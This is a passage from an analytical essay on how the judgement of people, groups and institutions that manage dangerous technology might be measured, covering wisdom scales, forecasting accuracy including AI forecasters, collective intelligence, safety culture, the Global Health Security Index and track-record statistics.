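Brienza, Kung and colleagues (2018) tried to reduce the biases of questionnaires while keeping their convenience (*Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*). Their Situated Wise Reasoning Scale asks people to recall a real conflict, such as a quarrel with a friend, and to write down when it happened and what they thought and felt. People then rate 21 statements about their thinking at the time, such as whether they put themselves in the other person's shoes or looked for a compromise. In data from 4,463 people, the scores appeared to be independent of self-deception and of the wish to make a good impression, unlike scores on general wisdom questionnaires. The new scale still depends on memory, and a steward could choose a conflict they had handled well.

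Brienza and colleagues also found that people were only modestly consistent from one situation to another, so one measurement may not reveal much about a person's usual wisdom. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) offers an explanation. In its model, whether people use what they know in a difficult situation depends on their emotional control, their concern for others and their willingness to explore. For example, a scientist may consider every side of a colleague's dispute but refuse to listen when somebody questions the safety of her own experiment.

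An assessor can partly make up for this by testing people in several situations. If the scores from any two situations have a correlation of r, the average over k situations has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For example, if r were 0.3, a single situation would be a poor guide, and it would take ten situations to reach a reliability of about 0.8. The situations should resemble those the steward will face, because an average score from ten family quarrels may be a poor predictor of how the steward would handle a reactor emergency. The AI teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied also behaved very differently from one task to the next.

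### Whether wisdom can be trained

Small changes in how people approach a problem can improve their scores. Baltes and Staudinger describe an experiment in which some people discussed a Berlin problem with somebody they knew and then had time to think alone before answering. Others only imagined such a conversation. Both methods raised scores by almost one standard deviation, about twice the nominees' lead over other people in Carinthia, but they may not have made people wiser in any lasting way.

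Grossmann and colleagues tested a longer programme in two diary experiments with more than 500 adults. Some participants wrote about important events in their day in the third person, for a month in one experiment and a week in the other. Their reasoning about personal conflicts became wiser, and in the month-long experiment it improved more than that of people who wrote in the first person. *Exploring the utility of state-level wise reasoning* (Brienza, 2017) reports that encouraging people to reason wisely in experiments also made their attitudes less polarised and more tolerant of other groups. Tolerance matters for stewards who have to cooperate with rivals, but neither set of studies tested decisions about a serious danger.

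It is hard to tell whether training changes people or only their answers. A course that tells people to reflect on their thoughts, and then asks them whether they do, should raise scores on the San Diego scale even if nothing else changes. Performance tests are less prone to this problem, but coaching could spoil them too once candidates learned the criteria. Simply asking for wisdom isn't enough to improve answers, and in an earlier study that Glück and colleagues mention, an instruction to give a wise answer made some people's answers worse.

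### Forecasting and the Brier score

Forecasting is an important part of foreseeing harm, and it is the component of wisdom with the best evidence behind it, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (o − p)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a safety officer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a valve will fail an inspection. If she says 80 per cent and it fails, her Brier score is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, where lower is better. If it passes, her score is 0.64. If 80 per cent is correct, her average score will be 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. Exaggerating to 100 per cent or hedging at 60 per cent would raise the average to 0.20. Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule because forecasters can expect their best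 score by reporting the probability they believe.

Somebody who always forecasts 50 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out. Lower scores are better, but getting one doesn't necessarily take skill. If only a tenth of the events in a set happen, anyone who says 10 per cent every time gets 0.09. An assessor should therefore compare each forecaster's score with the score from always forecasting the base rate, the usual frequency of such events, as *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) does.

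People have shown large and lasting differences in accuracy in forecasting tournaments. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters, the best performers, predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

Some evidence also links good written reasoning to good results. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) scored forecasters' written explanations. A group's combined forecast became more accurate when it gave more weight to people whose explanations were good on average, but the quality of a single explanation helped little. Like the research on wise reasoning, this finding supports judging people on many decisions.

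The Brier score has a serious weakness for this purpose because it barely penalises large relative errors about rare events. If the true probability is p and a forecaster says q, the error adds (q − p)² to the average score. Suppose the true chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000 and a steward says it is 1 in 100,000. This hundredfold error adds only about one millionth. An assessor would need around 16,000 similar questions to distinguish this steward with reasonable confidence from one who gave the correct figure. An excellent record on elections and interest rates therefore gives little direct evidence about someone's judgement of rare catastrophes.

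### AI forecasters against people

AI systems closed most of the gap with the best human forecasters between late 2025 and late 2026. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that the best AI model had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 on ForecastBench, a test run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters scored 0.081, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, which adds that the typical member of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd within a year. The 0.02 difference between the model and the superforecasters is about how much a forecaster's score would worsen from missing the true probability by 14 percentage points on every question.

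In early 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus compared a team of AI bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. The bots scored −1.25, where zero means the two groups did equally well, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. They had scored −20.03 in the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Then in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, and other AI systems came second and fifth.

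In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* said that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The human forecasts dated from 2024, and the forecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated them. Many of the questions also came with a price from a prediction market, where people bet on events, and one earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices.

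*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined whether forecasters who are given a market price do better than they would by copying it. By August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough resolved questions had done worse than the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, none had reliably beaten it, including the superforecasters, so the result doesn't show that people are better than AI. It does mean that a good score on these questions may reflect other people's judgement, and a steward facing a new danger will often have no market price to copy.

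The Metaculus results are harder to dismiss, because the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts and the human competition was current. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* concludes that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But stewards often need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a large cyberattack would be if a company released a certain model. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute is now using a computer game to test causal forecasts, because researchers can replay a game with one decision changed and see what difference it makes.

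Forecasts about AI have also been poor. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one. One miss is weak evidence, since events given a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in twenty, but both people and AI systems had underestimated AI progress year after year. Long-range forecasts are harder to check. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, two AI systems gave chances of 7 and 8.8 per cent that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent. Their agreement is reassuring, but nobody can score the forecasts until 2040, and all three forecasters could be making the same mistake.

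### Testing AI advisers for more than prediction

An adviser can predict accurately and still give bad advice, for instance by ignoring people who would be harmed. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) tests more than prediction. It uses questionnaires, tests and games to compare AI models with people on individual, interpersonal and social rationality. This is closer to a test of wisdom, but rationality is not the same as wisdom, since a perfectly rational adviser could help a selfish client at everyone else's expense.

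Johnson and colleagues propose a more direct test. They would give AI systems dilemmas like those researchers use to measure wise reasoning in people, and have human experts mark both the reasoning and the decision. The dilemmas would have to be new, since the published ones may be in the models' training data. Some would concern the AI system's own conduct, such as whether to carry out a morally doubtful request. Other AI models could do the marking if their marks agreed with people's.

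This test is still a proposal, and a good imitation of wisdom might pass it. Questionnaires are even less suitable, because a developer could quickly train a model to agree with every wise statement. An assessor would learn more by planting a fault and checking whether the model reports it, as with any other steward, especially if the model had a reason to overlook the fault. Johnson and colleagues accept that advance testing cannot replace experience in the world, and they recommend introducing such systems slowly.

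### What the scores have not predicted

No wisdom test has been shown to predict better decisions about dangerous technology. Dong and colleagues' review of thirty years of studies covers how wisdom scores relate to age, intelligence, personality, self-esteem and well-being, because researchers have studied those links most. People with higher scores tend to be more open to experience and to have greater well-being, but neither is evidence that they would, for example, shut down a faulty reactor in time. Glück and Weststrate say that no measure yet predicts wise behaviour even in ordinary life.

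Swartwood doubts that better questionnaires would help. He argues that existing tests may detect some things a person needs to be wise, but that they don't measure practical wisdom itself, and he suggests studying it without expecting to measure it. An assessor could still use the tests to identify people who lack one of the things wisdom requires, such as a director who cannot name a single way her plan might fail.

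Even a test with some predictive power would not change the overall risk much. Suppose scores correlated at 0.25 with good stewardship, which is optimistic because the tests correlate no more strongly than that with one another. If an organisation hired only the top tenth of candidates, the average recruit would be a better steward than about 67 per cent of all candidates. That improvement would be useful in a control room, but it falls far short of the reliability needed if 180,000 people could each end civilisation.

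To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between people's scores on a wisdom test and how safely they handle dangerous technology, researchers would need about 190 people who had made comparable decisions. That is probably more than all the national leaders who have ever controlled nuclear weapons, but far fewer than the people who run laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Researchers could test a few hundred laboratory heads and then compare their scores with leaks, inspection results and how quickly each laboratory reported its mistakes. They would have to allow for differences in equipment, staff and rules, since these can give a laboratory a good safety record even under a mediocre director.

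## Measuring the judgement of groups, institutions and countries

A wise laboratory director may never hear about a leak because her staff are afraid to report it or each assumes that somebody else has. Assessors therefore have to test groups as well as individuals. Researchers have tried to measure the judgement of small teams, citizens' forums, nuclear plants, countries and civilisations, but they have rarely been able to check the results against a real disaster. The main exception is an index of countries' readiness for epidemics, published a few months before COVID-19 spread around the world.

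### Whether groups have a general intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) tested whether the same pattern appears in groups. In the first study, 40 groups of three people did tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources, then played draughts against a computer. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people did a wider range of tasks, then an architectural design exercise.

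Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, with an average correlation of 0.28 in the first study. Factor analysis, a method of looking for a common influence behind several scores, gave a single factor that accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in the first study and 44 per cent in the second. Woolley and colleagues called this factor collective intelligence, or c. In the first study, a group's c correlated at 0.52 with its success at draughts, while its members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.18.

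Across both studies, c correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the cleverest member (0.19). It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26), and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). If the same were true of safety boards, an assessor could test a board in an afternoon and predict how well it would handle many other problems.

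The figure of 43 per cent sounds more impressive than it is. If k tasks all correlate with one another at r, the first factor accounts for a share of

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

With five tasks and an average correlation of 0.28, the factor's share of the variance comes to 42 per cent. Five unrelated tasks would give 20 per cent. The factor therefore mostly restates the modest correlations between the tasks and adds little further evidence.

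Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from six samples and concluded that no general factor explained much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. Credé told the World Economic Forum (*We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork*, 2017) that leadership, communication and decision-making skills all matter, and that no single factor can replace them. He and Howardson also suspected that differences in effort had inflated the correlations between tasks, since a group that isn't trying will do badly on all of them. In a reply, *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) argued that the data did not support this explanation.

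Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) found 19 separate samples, seven of them independent of Woolley and her co-authors. Woolley's circle reproduced the factor in every attempt, but every independent attempt failed at least partly. *Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2016) did find a common factor, but the members' own intelligence accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis tested groups that worked together online. Success in the most complex task, running an imaginary sweet factory, had correlations of only 0.02, 0.01 and 0.15 with success in the other three. Barlow concludes in *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* that performance depends mainly on what the task requires and how the group communicates.

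The pattern does not necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake, because the teams used different tasks, and Rowe and colleagues doubt that some of Barlow and Dennis's were reliable. When Rowe and colleagues pooled the available studies, c correlated at 0.26 with groups' performance on a later task, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.40. Members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.06 in the few studies that measured it. Earlier reviews, however, had put that correlation at 0.28, which would make average intelligence about as good a predictor as c.

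The largest analysis in favour of the factor is *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor, and that the way a group worked together predicted c better than the skills or mix of its members. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that Riedl's team pooled only its own studies and left out published ones that mostly disagreed. Their own experiment favoured two factors over one, but with only 29 groups of students it was too small to be conclusive. In November 2025, two of the factor's defenders and a new colleague reanalysed the 22 studies in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), and found that a hierarchy of collective memory, attention and reasoning fitted the data best. Even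 on this account, an assessor would learn more from a group's separate scores than from its total.

The kind of task matters more for stewardship. Rowe and colleagues cite a review that found a single factor only across well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles. Tasks that involved planning, creativity or conflicting motives needed several factors. Deciding whether to release a new organism is the second kind of task, so a board's score on puzzles may be a poor guide to how it would decide.

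Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, are more hopeful. They compare collective intelligence to a tightrope walker's pole, which helps with balance against both a gust of wind and a shaky leg. Besides c, they draw on research about committed minorities, small numbers of people whose views hardly change in response to the majority's. Clair Patterson, who warned about lead in the environment, and the chemists who discovered the damage to the ozone layer began as such minorities. A good steward has to listen to people like this without giving in to every crank, and the tests of c do not measure whether a group can do so. Psychologists have a suitable exercise, the hidden-profile task, in which each member holds facts that the others lack and the group reaches the right answer only if members share them.

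### Condorcet's threshold

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved how accurate individuals must be for majority voting to become more reliable as a group grows. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and each member independently has the same chance of choosing correctly. If that chance is above 50 per cent, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100 per cent as the group grows, but if it is below 50 per cent, the majority's chance falls towards zero.

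If three inspectors independently judge whether a valve is safe, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the probability that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent. The probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2 per cent. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time.

| Each member is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
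|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 75% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 51% | 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 49% | 49% | 47% | 42% | 26% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% | Nearly 0% |

In a body of 1,001 people, raising each member's chance of being right from 49 to 51 per cent would raise the chance of a correct group decision from 26 to 74 per cent. Few other results in this field give such a clear minimum for individual judgement.

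But members of a real group are rarely independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, a secret ballot does not solve this, because voters who never speak to one another may still have read the same evidence, learned the same methods or sat in the same hot room. Suppose 101 experts rely on one safety report. Nine times out of ten the report is sound, and each expert has a 65 per cent chance of being right. One time in ten it is misleading, and the chance drops to 15 per cent. Each expert is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent if the experts were independent. Adding 10,000 experts would not help, since nearly all the remaining mistakes come from the report, but commissioning a second report from people who use different methods might.

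Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say that real voters "notoriously" violate the assumption of independence. They prove a more modest theorem, that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. The experts fit this description, because their majority is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for an individual. That is still far too unreliable for a decision that could end civilisation.

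High average accuracy can also hide a failure to catch dangerous cases. Suppose one in a hundred launches is dangerous and every member of a review board approves everything. Each member is right 99 per cent of the time, far above Condorcet's threshold, but the board approves every dangerous launch, however many members it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version of the theorem that rules this out by requiring each voter to be right more than half the time whatever the facts are. For a safety board, that means both when a launch is dangerous and when it is safe. An assessor could test how well members detect danger by secretly adding known faults to the proposals they review.

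The 50 per cent threshold also applies only to majority voting. If any one of a board's 11 independent members could stop a launch, each would need only about a 34 per cent chance of spotting a danger for the board to catch 99 per cent of dangers. But the board would also block many safe launches. If each member wrongly objected to 5 per cent of them, the board would block 43 per cent.

### How deliberation changes a group's reasoning

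Members of most boards and parliaments talk to one another, which Condorcet's voters need not do. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures whether discussion has connected what people want to their reasons for wanting it. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) applied it to 19 forums, most of them made up of randomly chosen citizens.

Each participant privately rates some 20 to 40 statements about the issue and ranks a handful of policies, once before the discussion and once after. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate how closely their ratings of the statements correlate and how closely their rankings of the policies correlate. Two people who share most of their reasons ought to prefer similar policies, and two people with different reasons ought to differ about policy to a similar extent. The gap between the two correlations shows how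 far a pair departs from this. On the scale that *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), a paper on AI language models, describes, the index for the group is

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap over all pairs).

If two members' reasons correlate at 0.6 but their policy rankings correlate at 0.1, the pair has a gap of 0.5. A group with an average gap of 0.5 scores 0, and a group with no gaps scores 1.

One forum considered options for a rough road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland, ranging from closing it to covering it in bitumen. Before the discussion, the participants agreed about many of the considerations but not about what to do, and the group scored −0.07. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this mismatch on misleading claims by both environmental and development interests. After the discussion, the group scored 0.49, as the average gap had roughly halved, from 0.53 to 0.26.

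This was an extreme case. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums, and the average gain from taking part was 0.113. In a Swedish study with a control group, people who filled in the questionnaires but did not deliberate showed no such improvement.

Some forums improved much more than others. The most effective step was to spend time at the start building the group, ideally by letting participants write their own rules for the discussion. Without this, complex issues were harder to reason about, and knowing that the result would directly affect policy may even have made reasoning worse. Niemeyer and colleagues suggest that people close to power argue tactically for the option they already favour. This is a concern for stewards, whose decisions are nearly always complex and consequential, but a board could take the same step in a morning.

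All 19 forums were in Western countries, and only 387 of their 722 members supplied usable answers. By design, the DRI also does not measure whether a group's conclusions are true. A panel whose members all believed, for the same mistaken reasons, that a reactor could never fail would score a perfect 1. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that participants answer in private, so they gain nothing by conforming. This addresses pretended agreement but not sincere shared mistakes, so the DRI is best used alongside a test of accuracy.

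### Safety culture in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators began to focus on organisations after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency started using the term "safety culture" for the attitudes and habits that make an organisation give safety the attention it deserves. Assessors survey and interview a plant's staff, watch them work and read their records to learn, for instance, whether people feel free to raise concerns and how managers respond.

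*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared such surveys with safety performance at 63 sites, almost the whole American industry. Plants where staff described a better culture tended to perform better on safety, but the link was clearer for the same year than for the year after. This leaves some doubt about which causes which, because a bad year may make workers think worse of their plant's culture. The outcomes were also fairly ordinary problems. No American plant had a meltdown in the period, so nobody could test whether the surveys would have predicted one.

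The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows why regulators wanted more than equipment data. In 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure. The plant's performance indicators had been good. Staff had seen signs of the leak for years, but managers had put production first. The NRC had accepted in 1990 that it could not quantify good operation. In 2006 it began to include safety culture in its regular oversight.

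Of the measures of groups, this survey comes closest to measuring stewardship, because it covers how people who run a dangerous technology treat bad news. Staff who are afraid of their managers may also be afraid to answer candidly, so an unusually cheerful result should be checked. An assessor could compare the answers with the number of faults that staff reported and the time managers took to fix them.

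### The Global Health Security Index meets COVID-19

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index, developed with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their readiness for epidemics. Researchers used public sources to answer 140 questions about each country, under six headings: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the wider risk environment. The average score was 40. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, while New Zealand came 35th with 54.

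COVID-19 began to spread within months. The United States went on to report more than a million deaths, while New Zealand kept the virus out for most of the first two years. *Rethinking pandemic preparation: Global Health Security Index (GHSI) is predictive of COVID-19 burden, but in the opposite direction* (Aitken, Chin and colleagues, 2020) found that countries with higher scores on the index had reported more cases and deaths per person.

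Age and record-keeping may explain part of this result, which would otherwise suggest that the index is worse than useless. High-scoring countries tend to be rich, and rich countries have older populations, whom COVID-19 was far more likely to kill. Rich countries also have the laboratories and registries to count the dead, and the index gives marks for some of these capacities. A country could therefore look worse because it was better at detecting disease. The table shows how much this can matter, using two invented countries with equal populations.

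| | Country A: older, counts every death | Country B: younger, counts one death in five |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Actual deaths | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Deaths expected for a population of that age | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| Actual deaths ÷ expected deaths | 0.8 | 2.0 |

A did ten times as badly as B on reported deaths. After correcting for under-reporting, A did twice as badly, and after also adjusting for age, A did less than half as badly as B.

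Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) made both corrections for real countries in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality standardised for under-reporting and age structure*. They divided each country's estimated excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) by the number expected given its mix of ages. They also adjusted for income. The relationship reversed, with higher-scoring countries having lower death rates.

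That result only partly restores the case for the index. Ledesma and colleagues took their estimates of excess deaths from one research institute's model. They did not find the link when they used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more heavily on reported deaths. Several of the researchers had also worked on the index, so they had an interest in the answer, although they published the results that went against them.

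*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (*The Lancet*, 2022) was less favourable. It covered 177 countries up to September 2021 and found that, after adjusting for age and other factors, preparedness indices, including this one, had no meaningful link with how many people caught the virus or how many of those infected died. Countries where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections. The study estimated that if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust between people, the world might have had 40 per cent fewer infections, assuming that trust caused the difference.

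The evidence that a high score saved lives is therefore mixed, and depends on which estimate of deaths a researcher uses. Even the favourable study describes an average across countries, which would not have warned anyone about the United States. The index's compilers noticed part of the problem in their second edition, in 2021, which gave the United States the lowest possible mark for public confidence in government but still ranked it first overall. The weighted total let its laboratories make up for this, but good laboratories are little use in an epidemic if people ignore advice based on their results.

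The index recorded the preparations countries had made, but how well they handled COVID-19 depended just as much on whether they used those preparations. Any score compiled from public documents has this weakness, including the grades that outsiders give AI companies, because a government or company can have a detailed plan and not follow it. An unannounced exercise would be a better test, because an assessor could measure how many hours a health ministry took to act on the first report of an unfamiliar disease.

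### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945, is the best-known judgement of how humanity is handling its technology. The *Bulletin* sets the clock closer to midnight when it judges the world to be closer to catastrophe. In January 2026 it moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest it has ever been. The furthest was 17 minutes, in 1991, at the end of the Cold War.

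The Doomsday Clock is set by judgement, without a formula. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the first clock for a magazine cover in 1947 and put it at seven minutes to midnight largely because it looked right. For years the magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided when to move it. Now a board of experts on nuclear weapons, climate, biology and new technology decides, after consulting a second group that includes Nobel prizewinners. The board asks whether humanity is safer or in more danger than it was a year ago, and how the present compares with the whole period since 1947.

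The clock would be a poor measuring instrument. It stood at seven minutes throughout 1962, even during the Cuban missile crisis, which was over before anybody could have reset it. Its scale has no unit, so nobody can say whether losing four seconds means that the risk rose by a tenth or doubled. The clock originally covered only nuclear war, but the *Bulletin* later added climate change and other dangers, so readings from 1953 and 2026 do not measure the same thing.

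The *Bulletin* presents the Doomsday Clock as a metaphor and a call to action. Its annual statement gives reasons that readers can check, such as the expiry of a treaty. With little extra work, the board could make its judgement more useful if, before the discussion, each member also wrote down a probability for each kind of catastrophe in the coming year. Outsiders could then see how far the experts disagreed and whether their estimates had changed.

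Even a perfectly accurate Doomsday Clock would measure the chance of catastrophe in a given period, not the quality of the people and institutions responsible for preventing it. That chance can rise because somebody has invented a cheaper weapon.

### Thresholds in the history of whole societies

Historical records can be used to look for a minimum on a much larger scale. Seshat, a databank that historians and archaeologists have helped to build, records features of hundreds of past states and other political units over thousands of years, including their population, territory, levels of administration, writing, texts and money. In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) used Seshat to study the order in which societies developed these features.

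Shin and colleagues found three phases. Societies first grew mainly in scale, adding people, land and layers of administration. Past a certain size, which they call the Scale Threshold, growth in scale gave way to improvements in handling information and running an economy, such as better records and currency. Societies that made enough of these improvements crossed a second threshold, the Information Threshold, and could then grow much larger. Societies differed a good deal before the second threshold and became more alike after it.

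This is the closest the historical evidence comes to a measured minimum of collective capacity. It fits the idea from control theory that a steward needs enough information about what it is trying to control. Shin and colleagues also suggest that it may help explain why some societies collapsed without an obvious outside cause. A state that had outgrown its means of handling information would presumably be slow to notice a failing harvest or a disloyal province.

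The suggestion about collapse is a hypothesis. The thresholds describe a typical path of development and do not show that a society below the second threshold was bound to fail. Their positions come from a statistical combination of many features, so nobody can convert them into a number of clerks or books that a modern state would need. Many of the records also cover the same regions in successive centuries, so there are fewer independent cases than records.

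A society can also process information well without being wise. An empire with excellent records could use them to tax its subjects into starvation, and every country that has nuclear weapons today is far beyond both thresholds. If there is a third threshold for societies that can destroy themselves, researchers cannot locate it from historical data, because no society in the databank had that power until very recently.

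### Which functions the measures cover

The table shows which of the five functions of a wise steward each measure covers. "Partly" means that a measure covers attitudes, rules or capacities but not what the steward does with them.

| Measure | Foreseeing harm | Weighing everyone affected | Holding back when warranted | Acting together | Noticing and correcting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective intelligence factor | No | No | No | Within a small group | No |
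| Accuracy of a majority vote | Yes, for yes-or-no questions | No | No | No | If the test includes planted faults |
| Deliberative Reason Index | No | Only those taking part | No | Partly | No |
| Safety culture assessment | Partly | No | Partly | Within the plant | Yes |
| Global Health Security Index | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Doomsday Clock | Judges the danger, not the steward | No | No | Counts treaties and their collapse | No |
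| Shin and colleagues' thresholds | No | No | No | No | Partly |

None of these methods measures whether a steward will hold back when that means losing money or an advantage over a rival. A safety culture survey can record whether staff say they would feel able to stop work, and the health index gives credit for rules on dangerous research, but neither shows whether anyone has accepted such a loss. Exercises are little help, because a manager who shuts down a simulated reactor loses nothing.

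Existing measures also do little to show whether a group considers people outside it. The DRI compares participants only with one another, so a forum could score well without considering foreigners or future generations. An assessor could adapt the experiments in which one generation decides how much of a shared pool to leave for the next, and have real boards play for substantial sums. Restraint would then cost the players money and benefit people outside the group, though the sums would still be tiny compared with what a company loses by delaying a product for a year.

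## Judging stewards by their record

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The people in charge of these weapons may be good at their job, or they may have been lucky. Bostrom thinks humanity has been lucky with its inventions so far, and not especially careful or wise. A good record is evidence of skill only if careless stewards would probably have had a worse one.

### The rule of three

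If the yearly risk p stays the same, the chance of n clean years in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest risk that fits such a run reasonably well, statisticians set this chance at 5 per cent and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true risk were any higher, n clean years would take the kind of luck that comes less than one time in twenty. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged this rule on surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. After 100 operations without a particular accident, a surgeon's true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

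For nuclear weapons, n is 81, so the yearly risk of their use in war is probably below 3/81, or about 3.7 per cent. That is a very weak guarantee, because a yearly risk that high would mean about a 98 per cent chance of nuclear use within the next century.

| Yearly risk to confirm | Clean years needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 3 million |

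A risk of 0.01 per cent a year matches the loosest of the regulators' limits when applied to extinction, and confirming it from the record alone would take about six times as long as people have had writing. Engineers solve this problem by watching many machines at once, since a hundred reactors provide a century of experience every year, but there is only one world to watch. The rule also assumes a constant risk, and few historians would say that 1962 and 1995 were equally dangerous.

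### When only survivors can check

Records are even less informative if the catastrophe would have killed everyone who might have read them. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that the Earth's long survival does not show that planet-destroying events are rare, because observers can only exist in places that have survived. They avoided this problem by using the date the Earth formed. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe had time to strike, yet the Earth formed rather late. From this they calculated, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that natural catastrophes of this kind strike at most once in a billion years. Nobody can do the same for nuclear weapons, because nobody knows the dates of any other civilisation.

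*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to show how large the bias can be. Suppose a catastrophe had a 50 per cent chance of happening in some past period, and humanity had a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Out of 100 worlds, 50 have no catastrophe, and 5 have one and survive it. People would find traces of a catastrophe in only 5 of the 55 worlds where they still exist, or 9 per cent, so they would underestimate the danger more than fivefold. In this model the true risk can exceed the apparent one by a factor of up to 1/Q, where Q is the chance of surviving the catastrophe.

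Philosophers dispute whether this reasoning applies to our own situation. Imagine 1,000 worlds with careful stewards, who run a risk of 0.01 per cent a year, and 1,000 with reckless ones, who run a risk of 1 per cent. After 81 years, 992 of the careful worlds and 443 of the reckless ones survive. A person drawn at random from all the survivors has a 69 per cent chance of living in a careful world, up from 50 per cent at the start, so survival is modest evidence of care. But if a coin toss first decides which kind of world to look at, and a survivor is then picked from that kind, the chance stays at 50 per cent because both kinds have survivors. In that case, survival is no evidence of care.

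*How to Select Observers* (2020) makes a similar distinction, finding that these effects tend to disappear if observers select themselves directly from the set of all such people, and tend to arise if something else picks them. It recommends that anyone who appeals to such effects, or dismisses them, should state every assumption.

The dispute matters less for nuclear weapons, because the use of one bomb, or even a large war, would probably leave many people alive to record it. If half of those who would otherwise be studying the question were still there, the estimated risk in the toy model would at most double. For a technology that could kill everybody, Q is close to zero, so a clean record might be worthless as evidence.

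### What near misses add

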